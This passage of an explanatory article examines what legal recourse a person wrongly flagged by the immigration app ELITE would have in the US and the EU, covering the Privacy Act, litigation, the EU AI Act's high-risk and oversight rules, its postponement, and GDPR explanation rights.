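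Suppose the wrongly flagged woman lives in Oregon and became a US citizen two years ago, but ELITE still marks her address because of an old immigration record. She would probably first learn of the mistake when officers arrived. She could show proof of citizenship and, if they arrested her anyway, claim damages from the government. The Privacy Act of 1974 also gives her, as a citizen, rights to see and correct federal records about her, although agencies can exempt many law enforcement records. Noncitizens without permanent residence generally lack those rights.

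A person who sues over ELITE might never get a ruling on the app itself. In the Woodburn case, officers' testimony revealed how they used ELITE, but the judge's injunction concerned warrantless arrests. Litigation can therefore reveal how a tool is used without deciding whether it is lawful. It also helps mainly people who have already been arrested, because someone with a mistaken pin in the app whom officers never visited has nothing to show a court.

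### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives regulators more access than the American rules do, but most of its duties for immigration tools don't apply yet. Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes AI that authorities use to assess the risk of irregular migration posed by someone who has entered or wants to enter the EU, and AI that helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. A provider can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

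A trained model that predicts absconding would probably count as high-risk under the Act. A tool like IPIC probably wouldn't, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. An authority could therefore avoid the Act by writing the rules by hand, even if the results were worse.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers to build high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. A reject button alone is not enough, because the overseer must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. An officer who can do all of this may still accept every recommendation to meet a daily quota, so a regulator would also have to look at how the office works.

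The Act requires providers and public authorities to register high-risk migration systems, but Article 49 puts the entries in a non-public part of the EU database. Under Article 78, technical documents for systems that immigration authorities develop themselves stay on those authorities' premises, where regulators' staff with security clearance can read them. The Act has no equivalent of the detailed public summary, so people outside government would still know little about a particular tool.

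These high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category, as the National Law Review reported that month. Under the Act's original text, systems already in use by public authorities had until August 2030 to comply.

In an EU country today, the wrongly flagged woman would have to rely on older law. If officials drew strongly on a score and the effects were serious enough, she could invoke the GDPR, as in the SCHUFA case. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in another credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may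 see. An immigration authority might rely on different exceptions, but a court could handle its secret criteria the same way.

From December 2027, an authority that uses a high-risk system to help make a decision about the woman will generally have to tell her. If the decision has serious adverse effects, she will also be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role, and she can complain to the regulator even if she gets no explanation. Exceptions for law enforcement could limit what she learns. If the tool only moves her file up a queue, without producing a decision about her, she may not receive a notice.
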